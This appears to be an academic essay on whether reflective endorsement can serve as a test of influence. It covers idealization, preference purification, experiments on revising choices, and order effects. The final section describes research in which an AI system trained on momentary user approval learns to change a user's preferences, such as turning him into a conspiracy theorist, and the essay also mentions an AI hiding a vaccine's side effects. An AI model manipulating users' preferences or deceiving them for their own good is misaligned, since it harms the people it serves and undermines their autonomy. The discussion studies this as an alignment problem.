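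We also have to decide what counts as a frame. If the photograph leaves Mara worrying for three years, the warranty gives her relief it wouldn't have given if she had seen the plain page. The warranty is then a different product for her, so her two choices don't conflict. Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating what the person experiences from the conditions under which she chooses. A red car is still red if someone else picks it for her, so its colour belongs to the option. Lasting worry would also remain if someone else made the choice, whereas a shudder that passes once she has clicked "buy" looks more like a condition of choosing. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw this boundary in different places.

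### Why improve the person at all?

Some philosophers hold that a person's attitudes make things good for her and don't merely reveal what is good. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks the more basic question of why, on that view, an improved Mara's attitudes would count for more than Mara's actual attitudes.

Enoch compares idealizing a person with checking a watch. We make sure the batteries are charged because we want to know the time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no such reason to check the batteries. Giving Mara information makes sense if there is an independent fact about what she should want. Anyone who denies that there is such a fact needs another reason for idealizing her. If they have none, Enoch suspects they do it only because her actual wants lead to implausible answers, and he considers that ad hoc.

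The challenge is less serious for beliefs than for choices. The failure rate of Mara's laptop doesn't depend on her opinion, so we can justify showing her the repair records the same way Enoch justifies charging the watch. But she has no similar records to consult when deciding how much peace of mind is worth.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replied that information has another purpose, which is to make a person's desires respond to her actual options. If she wants something only because she misunderstands it, she wants it as she imagines it, not as it is. Sobel compares informing her to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The experimenter cleanses her palate between samples and varies their order so that she gets an accurate impression of each flavour. No one has to know beforehand which flavour she ought to prefer, and the experimenter can run the test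 double-blind.

Sobel also finds it odd to suggest that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they wanted, since critics often complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want. This is a fair reply for very ambitious idealizations, but it is less reassuring for modest ones such as "Mara after a good night's sleep", because a researcher may be able to guess what she will say.

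Sobel's argument justifies correcting Mara's picture of life with a broken laptop. If she imagines losing all her files when she actually has a backup, her desire for the warranty isn't a response to what a failure would be like. But the frightened Mara and the calm one may both picture a failure accurately and still disagree about how much a 20% chance of it should matter. We can't decide which of them to follow by learning more about the option. Dorsey, another philosopher, argues that both sides have overlooked how different the roles of idealization can be. Correcting a false picture and settling a conflict between two accurate ones are good examples, and Sobel's reply explains the first much better than the second.

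In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch maintained his objection against Sobel. But according to Sobel, Enoch had already conceded that the objection doesn't rule out revisionary theories, which propose a better way of talking about value rather than claim to describe what people already mean. Someone who offers a test of influence can take the same position by recommending informed approval as the standard for judging influence and defending that recommendation on its merits.

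### Define the conditions by procedure alone

Tarsney took this approach by asking only for relevant information and adequate time. A researcher can provide both without first deciding whether fear is an error, which avoids most of the circularity.

The drawback is that we must accept whatever people conclude, even when someone like the man with the herbal remedy reads every trial and still trusts it. The test lets us say that the assistant moved Mara towards the view she would hold on reflection, but not that she reasoned well. We therefore can't use a purely procedural test to identify which responses are biases.

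Applying the words "relevant" and "adequate" also takes judgement. Mara may regard the photograph as relevant because it shows her what losing a laptop is like. A statistician may say that she learns nothing new from it. The researcher must decide whether to include it, and either choice could change Mara's answer. Including everything doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher must still choose an order and a layout, which are frames in Bernheim and Rangel's sense.

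A similar question arises about how long Mara should reflect, since she might change her mind after a month even if a weekend seems adequate. Tarsney answers that the time should suit the difficulty of the question. This is sensible, but someone must judge when more thought has stopped being worthwhile. These judgements are much narrower than a complete theory of rationality, and people who disagree about fear may still agree that a weekend is long enough to think about a $90 warranty.

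### Accept any standard that approves itself

We could instead let Mara choose the conditions for her own reflection. If the actual Mara chooses them, she will judge all her other opinions by her opinions about how to reflect, but those will go untested, even if she wants to decide everything by her first impression. If an improved Mara chooses them, we first need to know how to improve her. One way to avoid both problems is to accept any standard she would still endorse after adopting it and judging it by its own criteria.

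That condition is too easy to meet. Suppose Mara is choosing between two standards for deciding whether to buy a warranty. The money standard favours whichever option costs less on average, and the calm standard favours whichever leaves her with fewer evenings of worry. She declines the warranty under the money standard and buys it under the calm standard. These are the results over three years.

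| Standard she adopts | Average cost | Evenings of worry |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $60 | 10 |
| Calm | $90 | 1 |

Now she uses each standard to choose between the two. By the money standard she picks the money standard, because it saves her $30, and by the calm standard she picks the calm standard, because it spares her nine evenings of worry. She uses the same facts both times, and neither standard contains a contradiction. We could break the tie by putting a price on an evening's worry, but the calm standard wins at $5 and the money standard wins at $2, so whoever sets the price decides the result.

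Self-approval does exclude some standards. "Do whatever most laptop owners advise" fails if most owners advise people to ignore the crowd. A demanding version excludes more by having Mara improve in small steps, approving each one before she takes it. She might agree to sleep on the decision and, once rested, agree to read the repair records. Because every step begins from her existing views, the process is less likely to give her a standard she would now find bizarre. But Mara may approve different steps if she starts by considering her bank balance than if she starts by considering her worries, so both standards could survive this version too.

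Anyone who avoids the problem this way can no longer criticize a consistent standard from outside, even one that always treats vividness as evidence.

### Adjust standards and verdicts to each other

In reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method, people compare their general standards with their verdicts on particular cases and revise either, giving neither automatic priority, until they fit together.

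Mara might begin with the standard that a single case should hardly ever change an estimate, which supports her verdict that the assistant's story moved her too far. Then she considers a laboratory that takes apart one burnt-out laptop and finds a design fault. This is also a single case, but she is sure it should greatly raise her estimate. She therefore adopts a better standard, on which a case matters to the extent that it would be more likely if the model were unreliable. Applying this standard elsewhere, she realizes she shouldn't have rejected a whole brand because of her neighbour's bad luck, and she changes that verdict.

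The method is openly circular, since its standards and verdicts support each other. This circularity is useful because an error in a standard or verdict can show up as a conflict with other judgements. Mara's first standard, for example, failed when she tried it on the laboratory's case, which she hadn't considered when she adopted it.

This approach can't guarantee that the starting judgements were sound. If Mara gives too much weight to vivid stories in every verdict, she can find a standard that fits her verdicts perfectly, but it will only make her bias more systematic. She also has to decide when to give up a simple standard to keep a verdict she feels sure of, and the method has no rule for this.

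Bernheim and Rangel encountered a related difficulty when they considered keeping only coherent choices. Any behaviour is coherent if we look at a small enough part of it, since a single choice always agrees with itself. Mara's choices on each page are coherent, because she buys at every price up to a fixed limit and never above it. The limit is $130 on the photograph page and $70 on the plain page. To reject the choices on one page as incoherent, we would need to know which set fits better with the rest of her life, such as whether she insures her phone and how she feels about past purchases.

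### State the value judgement openly

The remaining option is to admit that the test contains a value judgement and let other people dispute it. A consumer regulator could announce that a photograph chosen to frighten customers is not an admissible frame, and explain why. Bernheim and Rangel prefer something like this to leaving the judgement implicit. They propose classifying a frame as provisionally suspect when it seems to hinder understanding but firm evidence is lacking. Anyone who disagrees can put the frame back and see whether the ranking changes. At a price of $50, putting the photograph back would not change Mara's ranking, so nobody would need to settle the dispute about it.

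Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, defend stated commitments in a different setting, the training of AI systems. They argue that developers should aim for competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, even if users would reward something else. They reject having affected groups negotiate the standards instead, because a negotiation among people with bad values could endorse those values.

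A stated rule can settle cases that Tarsney's definitions let through, such as the AI system that hides a vaccine's side effects. Kazeev and Phan rule out deceiving people for their own good, however beneficial the result, because a system trained only to produce good outcomes would learn to tell helpful lies.

The drawback is that the standard may no longer be the person's own. Tarsney wanted to avoid letting developers and regulators impose their values, and stating those values openly doesn't prevent that. Kazeev and Phan answer that their standards reflect what people want from AI when they think about it. That is a claim about reflective endorsement, so they justify their rule with the test it was supposed to replace. If someone denied that people want this on reflection, Kazeev and Phan would have to say how people should reflect.

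Even so, an explicit rule is easier to challenge than a hidden one. The shop can argue that its photograph informs customers about the misery of losing their work, and the regulator can ask for evidence. If the regulator had said only that "a rational customer" would decline the warranty, the shop would have had much less to dispute. But this helps only if people have a real opportunity to object and someone is willing to change the rule.

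### When the remaining circle does harm

None of these approaches removes every prior judgement about good reasoning. Whether that matters depends on how the judgement gets into the test. If a consumer group excludes the photograph page because customers who see it buy more warranties, and then announces that customers prefer not to have a warranty, it has assumed its conclusion. It would be better to decide, before seeing any sales figures, to exclude every page after which more than one customer in five misunderstands what the warranty covers. That rule could just as easily exclude a plain page with confusing small print.

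A simple check is to imagine that Mara had declined the warranty after seeing the photograph and bought it on the plain page. If we would still exclude the photograph, our reason for excluding it doesn't depend on wanting her to decline. Sobel's double-blind ice cream test protects against the same kind of rigging. Neither precaution shows that we chose the right rule, because a person can apply a bad rule impartially.

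For beliefs about matters of fact, we can also check the rule against what happens. Suppose 20 of 100 laptops fail. One customer relies on a frightening story and gives each laptop a 60% chance of failing, while another relies on the records and says 20%. A common score for forecasts is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a working laptop as 0, so lower is better. The first customer scores 0.32 and the second 0.16. The first customer may refuse to accept this score, and we can't prove that she should accept it without relying on some standard of evidence. But the laptops will fail at the same rate whichever standard she prefers, and she will lose money if she keeps betting on her forecasts. The circularity is fairly harmless here because a bad standard of reasoning tends to produce errors that people can discover.

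Mara's two responses to the photograph can't be checked this way. If she knows the odds and the terms, and has an accurate idea of what a failure would be like, she makes no false prediction on either page. A regulator can still have good reasons to ban the photograph. But a regulator who bans it is deciding how much her fear should count, and would mislead the public by presenting that decision as Mara's own.

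## Does careful reflection settle on one answer?

Mara buys the warranty when she sees the photograph and declines it on the plain page. If careful thought led her to the same choice whichever page she saw, we could treat that choice as her own and the other as a mistake, without first deciding how much her fear should count. Many behavioural economists assume such a choice exists. Others doubt it, and since the 1960s experimenters have tested the idea by showing people their own inconsistencies and letting them reconsider.

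### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

In 1990 Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked some students whether they would rather have a coffee mug or various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Both groups could go home with either a mug or the money, yet the first group valued the mug at a median of $3.12 and the second at $7.12, probably because people give more weight to a loss than to an equal gain.

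Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, agree that something about this is irrational. Already holding the mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly. But we can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Preference purification is meant to answer such questions by reconstructing the preferences a person would have acted on without errors of reasoning. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This idealized-reasoner test gives a single answer only if the idealized person's preferences stay the same across frames, an assumption that Infante and colleagues point out Thaler and Sunstein never defend.

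Infante and colleagues' counterexample starts with Joe, who picks whichever of cream cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, and would pay slightly extra for it. The cafeteria's director wants to arrange the counter to suit Joe's purified preference, so she has to work out what he would choose if he made no errors. They call this improved Joe SuperReasoner. He has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and he knows everything ever published, but his feelings are the same as Joe's.

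SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If some formula turned those facts into a single correct ranking, he could calculate it, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists. Suppose his reasons leave the choice open. Like Joe, he still feels inclined to take whichever food is at the front. He doesn't believe its position makes it more valuable, and he could resist if he had a reason to. Infante and colleagues conclude that he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by following this inclination, so his choices can depend on the display, as Joe's do.

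Requiring a rational person to rank every pair of options would not help the director learn what Joe already prefers. SuperReasoner could make up a ranking to meet the requirement, but nothing about Joe determines which ranking that would be.

It doesn't help to identify SuperReasoner with the slow, reflective system that psychologists often contrast with a fast, automatic one. Infante and colleagues note that the reflective system evolved later and may mainly help the automatic one with hard problems. So we can't simply assume, as Masatlioglu and Vu's model does, that the reflective system could produce complete and consistent preferences by itself.

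If Infante and colleagues are right, the cafeteria can steer Joe without exploiting an error. The display passes the response version of the idealized-reasoner test, because SuperReasoner would respond to it the same way. The outcome version yields no result, because SuperReasoner has no settled choice for the display to move Joe towards or away from. Anyone who objects to the cafeteria putting the cake in front to sell more of it therefore needs a different reason.

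The argument doesn't apply to every choice. Some energy suppliers sell exactly the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues are willing to call this a mistake because we can safely assume that people would rather pay less for the same thing. We can rank the tariffs by price whatever the customer thinks of them, but we have no similar way to rank cake against fruit, or $90 against three years with less worry.

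### Can we find Joe's preference without an inner agent?

Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that no psychological theory supports this picture. In *On the Econ within* (2016), the philosopher Hausman replies that we can identify some purified preferences without relying on that picture. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts show that health matters more to Joe than sweets do, and that he would prefer fruit.

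Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in ‘On the Econ within’ with some equally ordinary facts. Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can stick too rigidly to their resolutions. When he isn't hungry and sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. If we asked Joe which of these moments shows his true self, his answer might also depend on when we asked.

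Regret would be better evidence if it didn't vary in this way. If Joe regretted eating the cake when he looked in the mirror, the next morning and while hungry in the cafeteria, Hausman's conclusion would be hard to reject. Infante and colleagues have shown that regret at one moment isn't enough to establish what Joe prefers, though they haven't shown that purification always fails.

In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends purification using a structural view of rationality instead of a procedural one. People are procedurally rational if they form their attitudes by reasoning correctly, and structurally rational if their attitudes fit together, however they formed them. Beck defines Joe's purified preferences as those of a version of Joe who is structurally rational but otherwise has attitudes as close as possible to Joe's own. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes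 that this requires choosing the fruit, and believes that the choice is up to him, then structural rationality requires him to intend to choose the fruit. We don't have to suppose that some hidden part of Joe has already reasoned this way.

But Joe could also make his attitudes consistent by giving up his intention to stay healthy. Beck accepts that several consistent versions of a person may be equally close to the actual one, and suggests breaking the tie with widely shared beliefs about welfare, such as that health is usually good for people. This tie-breaker is reasonable for Beck, who treats purified preferences as evidence of what is good for someone. It is less helpful for judging influence by the person's own standards, because other people's beliefs then decide ties.

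### The form and order of information

Even a person with settled values has to receive information in some form. Velleman's objection to Brandt's theory was that the same fact can affect us differently in words, figures and pictures, and that none of these is the one correct way to represent it. Mara could read that 15 laptops in 100 fail, or watch 15 owners describe their failures and 85 others say that nothing happened. Both would give her the same failure rate, but they might lead her to different choices.

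Sobel, Rosati and Loeb raised related problems about the order in which someone learns the facts and the standpoint from which she considers them. To compare lives with full information, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside. But living one life could change how she experienced the next. A quiet life might feel restful after a frantic one and dull after another quiet one. Even if she could forget each life before trying the next, she would still have to remember them all to compare them, and she would judge them with a particular temperament.

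These objections are most serious for theories that require full information. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions don't require Mara to experience every possible life. The order and form of the information could still affect her conclusion, but researchers can at least test whether they do.

### Allais's gambles and Savage's second thoughts

Most experiments on reconsidering choices concern expected utility theory. Under this theory, a rational person acts as if she gave each outcome a number, its utility, and chose the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The theory follows from a set of rules, called axioms, about how choices should fit together.

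The economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that lead many people to break these rules. In one version of the problem, the first choice is between Gamble 1, which pays $500,000 for certain, and Gamble 2, which offers a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is between Gamble 3, which offers an 11% chance of $500,000, and Gamble 4, which offers a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many people choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, but Gamble 4 over Gamble 3.

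No set of utilities can justify both choices. Let the utility of nothing be zero, the utility of $500,000 be u and the utility of $2,500,000 be v. Anyone who prefers Gamble 1 must have

u > 0.10v + 0.89u, and therefore 0.11u > 0.10v.

Anyone who prefers Gamble 4 must have 0.10v > 0.11u, which is the opposite.

Leonard Savage, whose axioms for the theory are among the best known, gave the popular answers when he first saw the problem. He then described the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

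| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | Nothing | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same on the tickets in the bottom row, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. Under the independence axiom, people should ignore outcomes that their options share, which makes the two choices identical. Savage asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, and decided that he wouldn't. He changed his second choice to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

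Infante and colleagues reply that Savage's axioms required him to change one of his choices but didn't determine which. He could have kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. He decided by consulting his preference in a third choice, which he happened to trust more. This is a sensible way to decide, but someone else might trust a different choice and end up with the opposite preferences.

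They also deny that the popular answers reveal a mistake about probability. Some economists explain these answers by saying that people act as if a 1% chance were larger than it is. But people who have just read that the chance of winning nothing is 1% would presumably give that figure if asked. They may instead care more about losing a certainty than about losing one percentage point of an already small chance.

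### Arguing with people about their choices

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) identifies MacCrimmon's 1968 study as the pioneering experiment on this subject. MacCrimmon asked business executives to make choices and read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory. He then discussed the principles with them for about half an hour and let them revise their choices. Most choices fitted the principles either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have unintentionally pushed the executives towards the principles.

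In 1974, Slovic and Tversky used written arguments instead of discussion. In one of their two experiments, participants read arguments for opposing choices in an Allais problem and in another problem with unknown odds, then made their own choices and rated the arguments. They rated the argument against the independence axiom as more convincing in both problems, yet most of them made the choices the axiom recommends in the Allais problem. The reflective endorsement test would be hard to apply to these participants, because their choices conflicted with the argument they endorsed.

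Slovic and Tversky also found that many people who broke the independence axiom kept breaking it after reading the case for it. Humphrey and Kruse found the same in two larger studies published in 2024 and 2025.

In 1999 Stanovich and West built on an idea of Slovic and Tversky's to interpret such disagreements. They suggested that if people who understand a problem better tend to favour one response, this is evidence that the response is correct. They compared people who differed in cognitive ability and in their inclination to reflect, and also gave people arguments on both sides to see which way their answers shifted. For several well-known biases, more thoughtful or better-informed people did favour the textbook answer. The pattern was much less clear for some problems that required people to use a general statistic with no obvious causal connection to the case.

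We can use this proposal without knowing the right answer in advance, but we need a separate measure of understanding. If we counted people as understanding the independence axiom only when they accepted it, we would be assuming the conclusion. People who do well on cognitive tests may also have learned the textbook answer at school. The proposal is more useful for Mara's estimate than for her wish to avoid worry, since someone can understand both web pages perfectly and still dislike worrying.

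### Reconsidering retirement investments

Benjamin and colleagues ran their own experiment, in which 596 Cornell students made hypothetical choices about retirement investments. The researchers broke the independence axiom into simpler rules so that students could judge each one without studying decision theory. Under one rule, a 50% chance of a 50% chance should count the same as a 25% chance.

The students first faced the same choices in several frames. When their answers conflicted, the computer displayed both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Students could then change either answer, both or neither. If their preferences went in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, they could rank the options or refuse to. Two to four weeks later, 237 students returned and repeated the procedure. The table shows these students' conflicting choices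 as a share of the possible conflicts.

| Type of conflict | First choices | After the second session |
|---|---|---|
| Different choices in different frames | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Circular preferences | 38.1% | 5.3% |
| Different choices when two-stage gambles became one-stage gambles | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Different choices after turning down a safe investment | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The last row concerns a choice between a safer and a riskier investment at age 50. In one frame, the students had already turned down a safe investment at age 35. In the other, they hadn't faced that decision. A student who follows expected utility theory would choose the same way in both frames, but some students continued to treat them differently.

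Mara might also think a failure would be worse if she had turned down a warranty than if nobody had offered her one. People often defend the Allais choices in a similar way, by saying that ending up with nothing is worse after giving up a certain $500,000. Benjamin and colleagues tested a related explanation, that turning down a safe payment makes people more willing to take risks. They found that about as many students became more cautious as became bolder, so this explanation doesn't account for the results.

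The students became much more consistent within each session, but that doesn't mean they were discovering stable preferences. Benjamin and colleagues found that 68.1% of the students' initial choices matched across the two sessions, held a few weeks apart, compared with 72.2% of their final, carefully reconsidered choices. Many students had faced different amounts of money in the second session, which could reasonably have changed their answers. But even among those who faced the same amounts, the match rate rose only from 72.5% for initial choices to 77.7% for final ones.

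Some of these differences may not matter, because students who like two investments equally may pick either. When students revised conflicting answers, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake and 38.4% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues think that in the latter cases deliberation had helped students understand their preferences better, but it could also have given them new ones. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made, make that possibility harder to dismiss.

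### People who break rules they have endorsed

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 laboratory participants which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any conflict. The rules included six axioms, six "control" rules that recommended the opposite, and some unrelated rules. The experimenters might later use a selected rule to make a choice that affected the participant's pay, so participants had a reason to take the decision seriously. They selected the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposite rules about 10% of the time, and 60% of participants selected all six axioms.

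The participants then chose among lotteries, and sincerely endorsing an axiom apparently did little to help them follow it. They broke the axioms they had selected in 30% of the relevant choices, compared with 24% for the axioms they hadn't selected.

Participants who had broken a rule they selected could change the choice, abandon the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. When the rule was an axiom, they changed only the choice 47% of the time, abandoned only the rule 13%, did both 3% and left the conflict alone 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards.

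Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data for each axiom separately and found that the result depended on two of the six. One was transitivity, which rules out circular preferences. The other was the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, if Mara picks laptop A from A, B and C, she shouldn't switch to B just because the shop runs out of C. For the other four axioms, including the independence axiom in Savage's argument, participants were not significantly more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite.

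Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. The table compares it with two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's results. The last two columns show how often people who had selected a rule but broken it changed their choices to follow it.

| Experiment | Selected the axiom | Selected its opposite | Revised to fit the axiom | Revised to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
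| Irrelevant alternatives, laboratory | 83% | 12% | 71% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives, online replication | 78% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| Independence, online | 75% | 25% | 31% | 31% |

The replication supports the original finding for irrelevant alternatives, but the effect is much smaller. The laboratory figure of 17% came from only 13 people. In the replication, at least 29% of participants selected both the axiom and its opposite, since the two percentages add up to 129%. Some of them must have understood the rules poorly or thought about them only briefly.

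The figures for independence count choices while the others average over people, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the online participants revised about as readily for independence as for irrelevant alternatives. Unlike with irrelevant alternatives, though, they were just as willing to revise in favour of the opposite of independence. Their revisions may therefore show that they wanted to keep to whatever rule they had selected, without showing that independence itself appealed to them.

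Bayle and colleagues suggest that people deliberately reject the independence axiom, but also that they find it too complicated to notice when they have broken it. If people reject the axiom, breaking it isn't a mistake by their own standards, but it might be one if they can't see that they have broken it.

Another of the four axioms makes me-too explanations of deliberate rejection less convincing.

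First-order stochastic dominance is the rule that people shouldn't choose a lottery if another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of winnings and a better chance of reaching some. Few people would defend breaking this rule, yet participants weren't significantly more likely to revise their choices to fit it than to fit its opposite. They probably failed to revise because the lotteries were difficult, and the same could be true for the independence axiom.

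Benjamin and colleagues' results also suggest that complexity matters, since students accepted most parts of the independence axiom once the researchers divided it into simple steps. People may also have more trouble with basic rules than with independence. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all the axioms of expected utility theory for each participant. For the vast majority, departures from independence were small compared with departures from more basic rules, such as ranking options consistently or preferring better chances of winning.

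### Did the experimenters cause the revisions?

People may revise a choice because they think the experimenter wants them to, since just pointing out a conflict suggests that something is wrong. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both Nielsen and Rehbeck's method and Humphrey and Kruse's as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching".

Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure this pressure by also asking students to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for conflicting choices, so being asked to reconsider wasn't usually enough to make them change an answer. But they may still have felt pressure to remove a conflict, which this comparison can't rule out because the matching pairs had none. Only about 1% of students' explanations for revising mentioned what the experimenters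 wanted, though people may not notice or admit such a motive.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules provide a better comparison, because participants who had selected and broken one of them also faced a conflict. These participants changed their choices to fit the opposite rule in 25 of 124 cases (20%), compared with 47% for the axioms. If both groups felt the same pressure, it could explain less than half of the revisions towards the axioms. But the groups may have differed in other ways, since few people selected the opposite rules. In the online experiment, the two rates were the same for independence, so pressure could explain all of those revisions.

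Reflection also seems to make people modestly more consistent when nobody points out a conflict to them. Benjamin and colleagues describe a study by Breig and Feldman, who gave people 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some of their answers. The average score rose from 0.676 to 0.761 on a scale where 1 means full consistency with expected utility theory. In three experiments by Sieck and Yates, asking people to write down reasons before choosing reduced the effect of framing but didn't eliminate it.

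### Order effects among philosophers

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of moral puzzles affected professional philosophers' answers about as much as other people's, even though philosophers spend years examining their own judgements. They gave both groups pairs of puzzles in different orders. Some concerned whether it is worse to harm one person as a means of saving others than as a side effect. The order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

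In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman published a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effects of order or framing. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or already had a stable opinion about it, were no less susceptible.

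These results are a problem for reflective equilibrium. If the first case someone considers affects the principles they accept, they can reach a consistent view that they wouldn't have reached by starting with a different case. The studies don't show that this always happens. Many philosophers would presumably give the same answers in either order, and a short delay in a survey is much less demanding than months of work on a problem.

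### When we can expect agreement

Reflection is most likely to settle on one answer when there is a fact to get right, as with the energy tariffs, or when people can easily see a conflict among their preferences and don't want to defend it. If Mara prefers a cheap warranty to a full one, the full one to none, and none to the cheap one, she will probably want to change at least one of those preferences. The experiments give less reason to think she will always change the same one.

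Agreement is least likely when she must weigh two things she cares about, such as saving money and avoiding worry, with no further fact to consult. She might become consistent by buying on both web pages or by declining on both.

A researcher could test whether the starting page matters by randomly assigning many customers to begin with one page or the other. Everyone would then see both pages and the repair records, take a weekend to think, and choose again a month later. If both groups declined the warranty equally often, and individual customers rarely changed their minds afterwards, that would be good evidence that the photograph's effect was temporary. If those who started with the photograph still bought more warranties, the researcher couldn't call either group's answer the reflective one without a further reason to prefer its starting point.

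## Can an influencer produce the endorsement that the test asks for?

If the page Mara sees first can affect what she decides after a month's thought, a shop that chooses the page may be able to affect her decision. A seller who wants customers to endorse its influence can either use methods they already approve of or change what they approve of. Dworkin required procedural independence to exclude approval that somebody else had shaped. An AI system might shape approval without anyone intending it, if its designers train it to please people and the easiest way to do that is to change what they like.

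### When the influence changes the judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem. Most models of how an AI system should serve a person give that person one fixed reward function, which scores whatever the system does. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. At each step the world is in a state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers everything about them that affects how they evaluate outcomes, including beliefs, preferences and moods. The system takes an action a, which can change both the world and the person. The model specifies the probability of each possible result:

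T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

A person in cognitive state θ gives each step a score, R_θ(s, a, s′). People can score steps that happen while they are in a different cognitive state. When Mara is calm, she can therefore judge what the assistant does to her when she is frightened, and vice versa.

A policy specifies what the system does in every situation. It is optimal for a cognitive state if it earns the highest expected total score when a person in that state rates every step. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for all the cognitive states the person could reach.

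In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his original state if the system stops. The original Bob scores each step −100 if the system shows him conspiracy theories and 10 if it leaves him alone. The influenced Bob scores the same two actions 100 and −100. These are the totals over three steps, starting with the original Bob.

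| Policy | Original Bob scores every step | Influenced Bob scores every step | Bob scores each step as it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | −300 | 300 | 100 |

The original Bob and the converted Bob prefer opposite policies, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. A system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction over three steps, judged at each step by the preferences he has then, will convert him. It loses 100 at the first step, when he still has his original preferences, and gains 100 at each of the next two. Over only two steps it would leave him alone, because converting him would earn 0 instead of 20.

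Recommender systems that learn from clicks work roughly this way, since each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases where the change is permanent. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's average score afterward would be higher than any policy could achieve without it.

Defending the conversion on the grounds that Bob is better off, with 100 points instead of 30, assumes that we can add up scores from different times and compare the scores of different selves. If the numbers come from asking Bob, the original Bob could prevent his conversion by reporting −1,000 instead of −100. The influenced Bob could then report a larger number of his own, and the model provides no way to tell which of them is exaggerating.

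### Which Bob should judge?

If we ask only the later Bob, the system just has to convert him. Converting him scores 100 with the later Bob, while leaving him alone scores only 10. The original Bob's objection doesn't count. A reflective endorsement test that asks people only after an influence has the same weakness, because the influence can change the person who judges it.

Asking the earlier Bob protects him here, but deferring to people's earlier selves can prevent them from growing. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that follows Charlie's original preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would pull him back if he began to lose interest.

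A system that serves the earlier person may still change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate it. An assistant that judges everything by his original ambition will still make him a poet and keep encouraging him, even though he then gives every step a score of −10.

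Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| What the system maximizes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's scores at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The final person's scores | Earlier objections don't count |
| The initial person's scores | People get stuck with early views or suffer for early goals |
| The scores of the person they would have become without the system | The system can't help them do better than that, and may still influence them harmfully |
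| The person's scores at each moment, provided that they develop as they would have without the system | Helpful influence is ruled out, and often the system can do nothing |
| The person's score for the next step only | Quick tricks still pay, and the system is less capable |
| The scores of one privileged cognitive state | Someone must choose that state, and the system may move the person away from it |
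| An outcome that every reachable self finds at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Making a system short-sighted seems a simple way to prevent it from converting Bob, since conversion takes time to produce results. But it wouldn't prevent clickbait, which works immediately because people click before they discover that the article is worthless. A system optimized over a longer period would account for disappointed readers clicking less.

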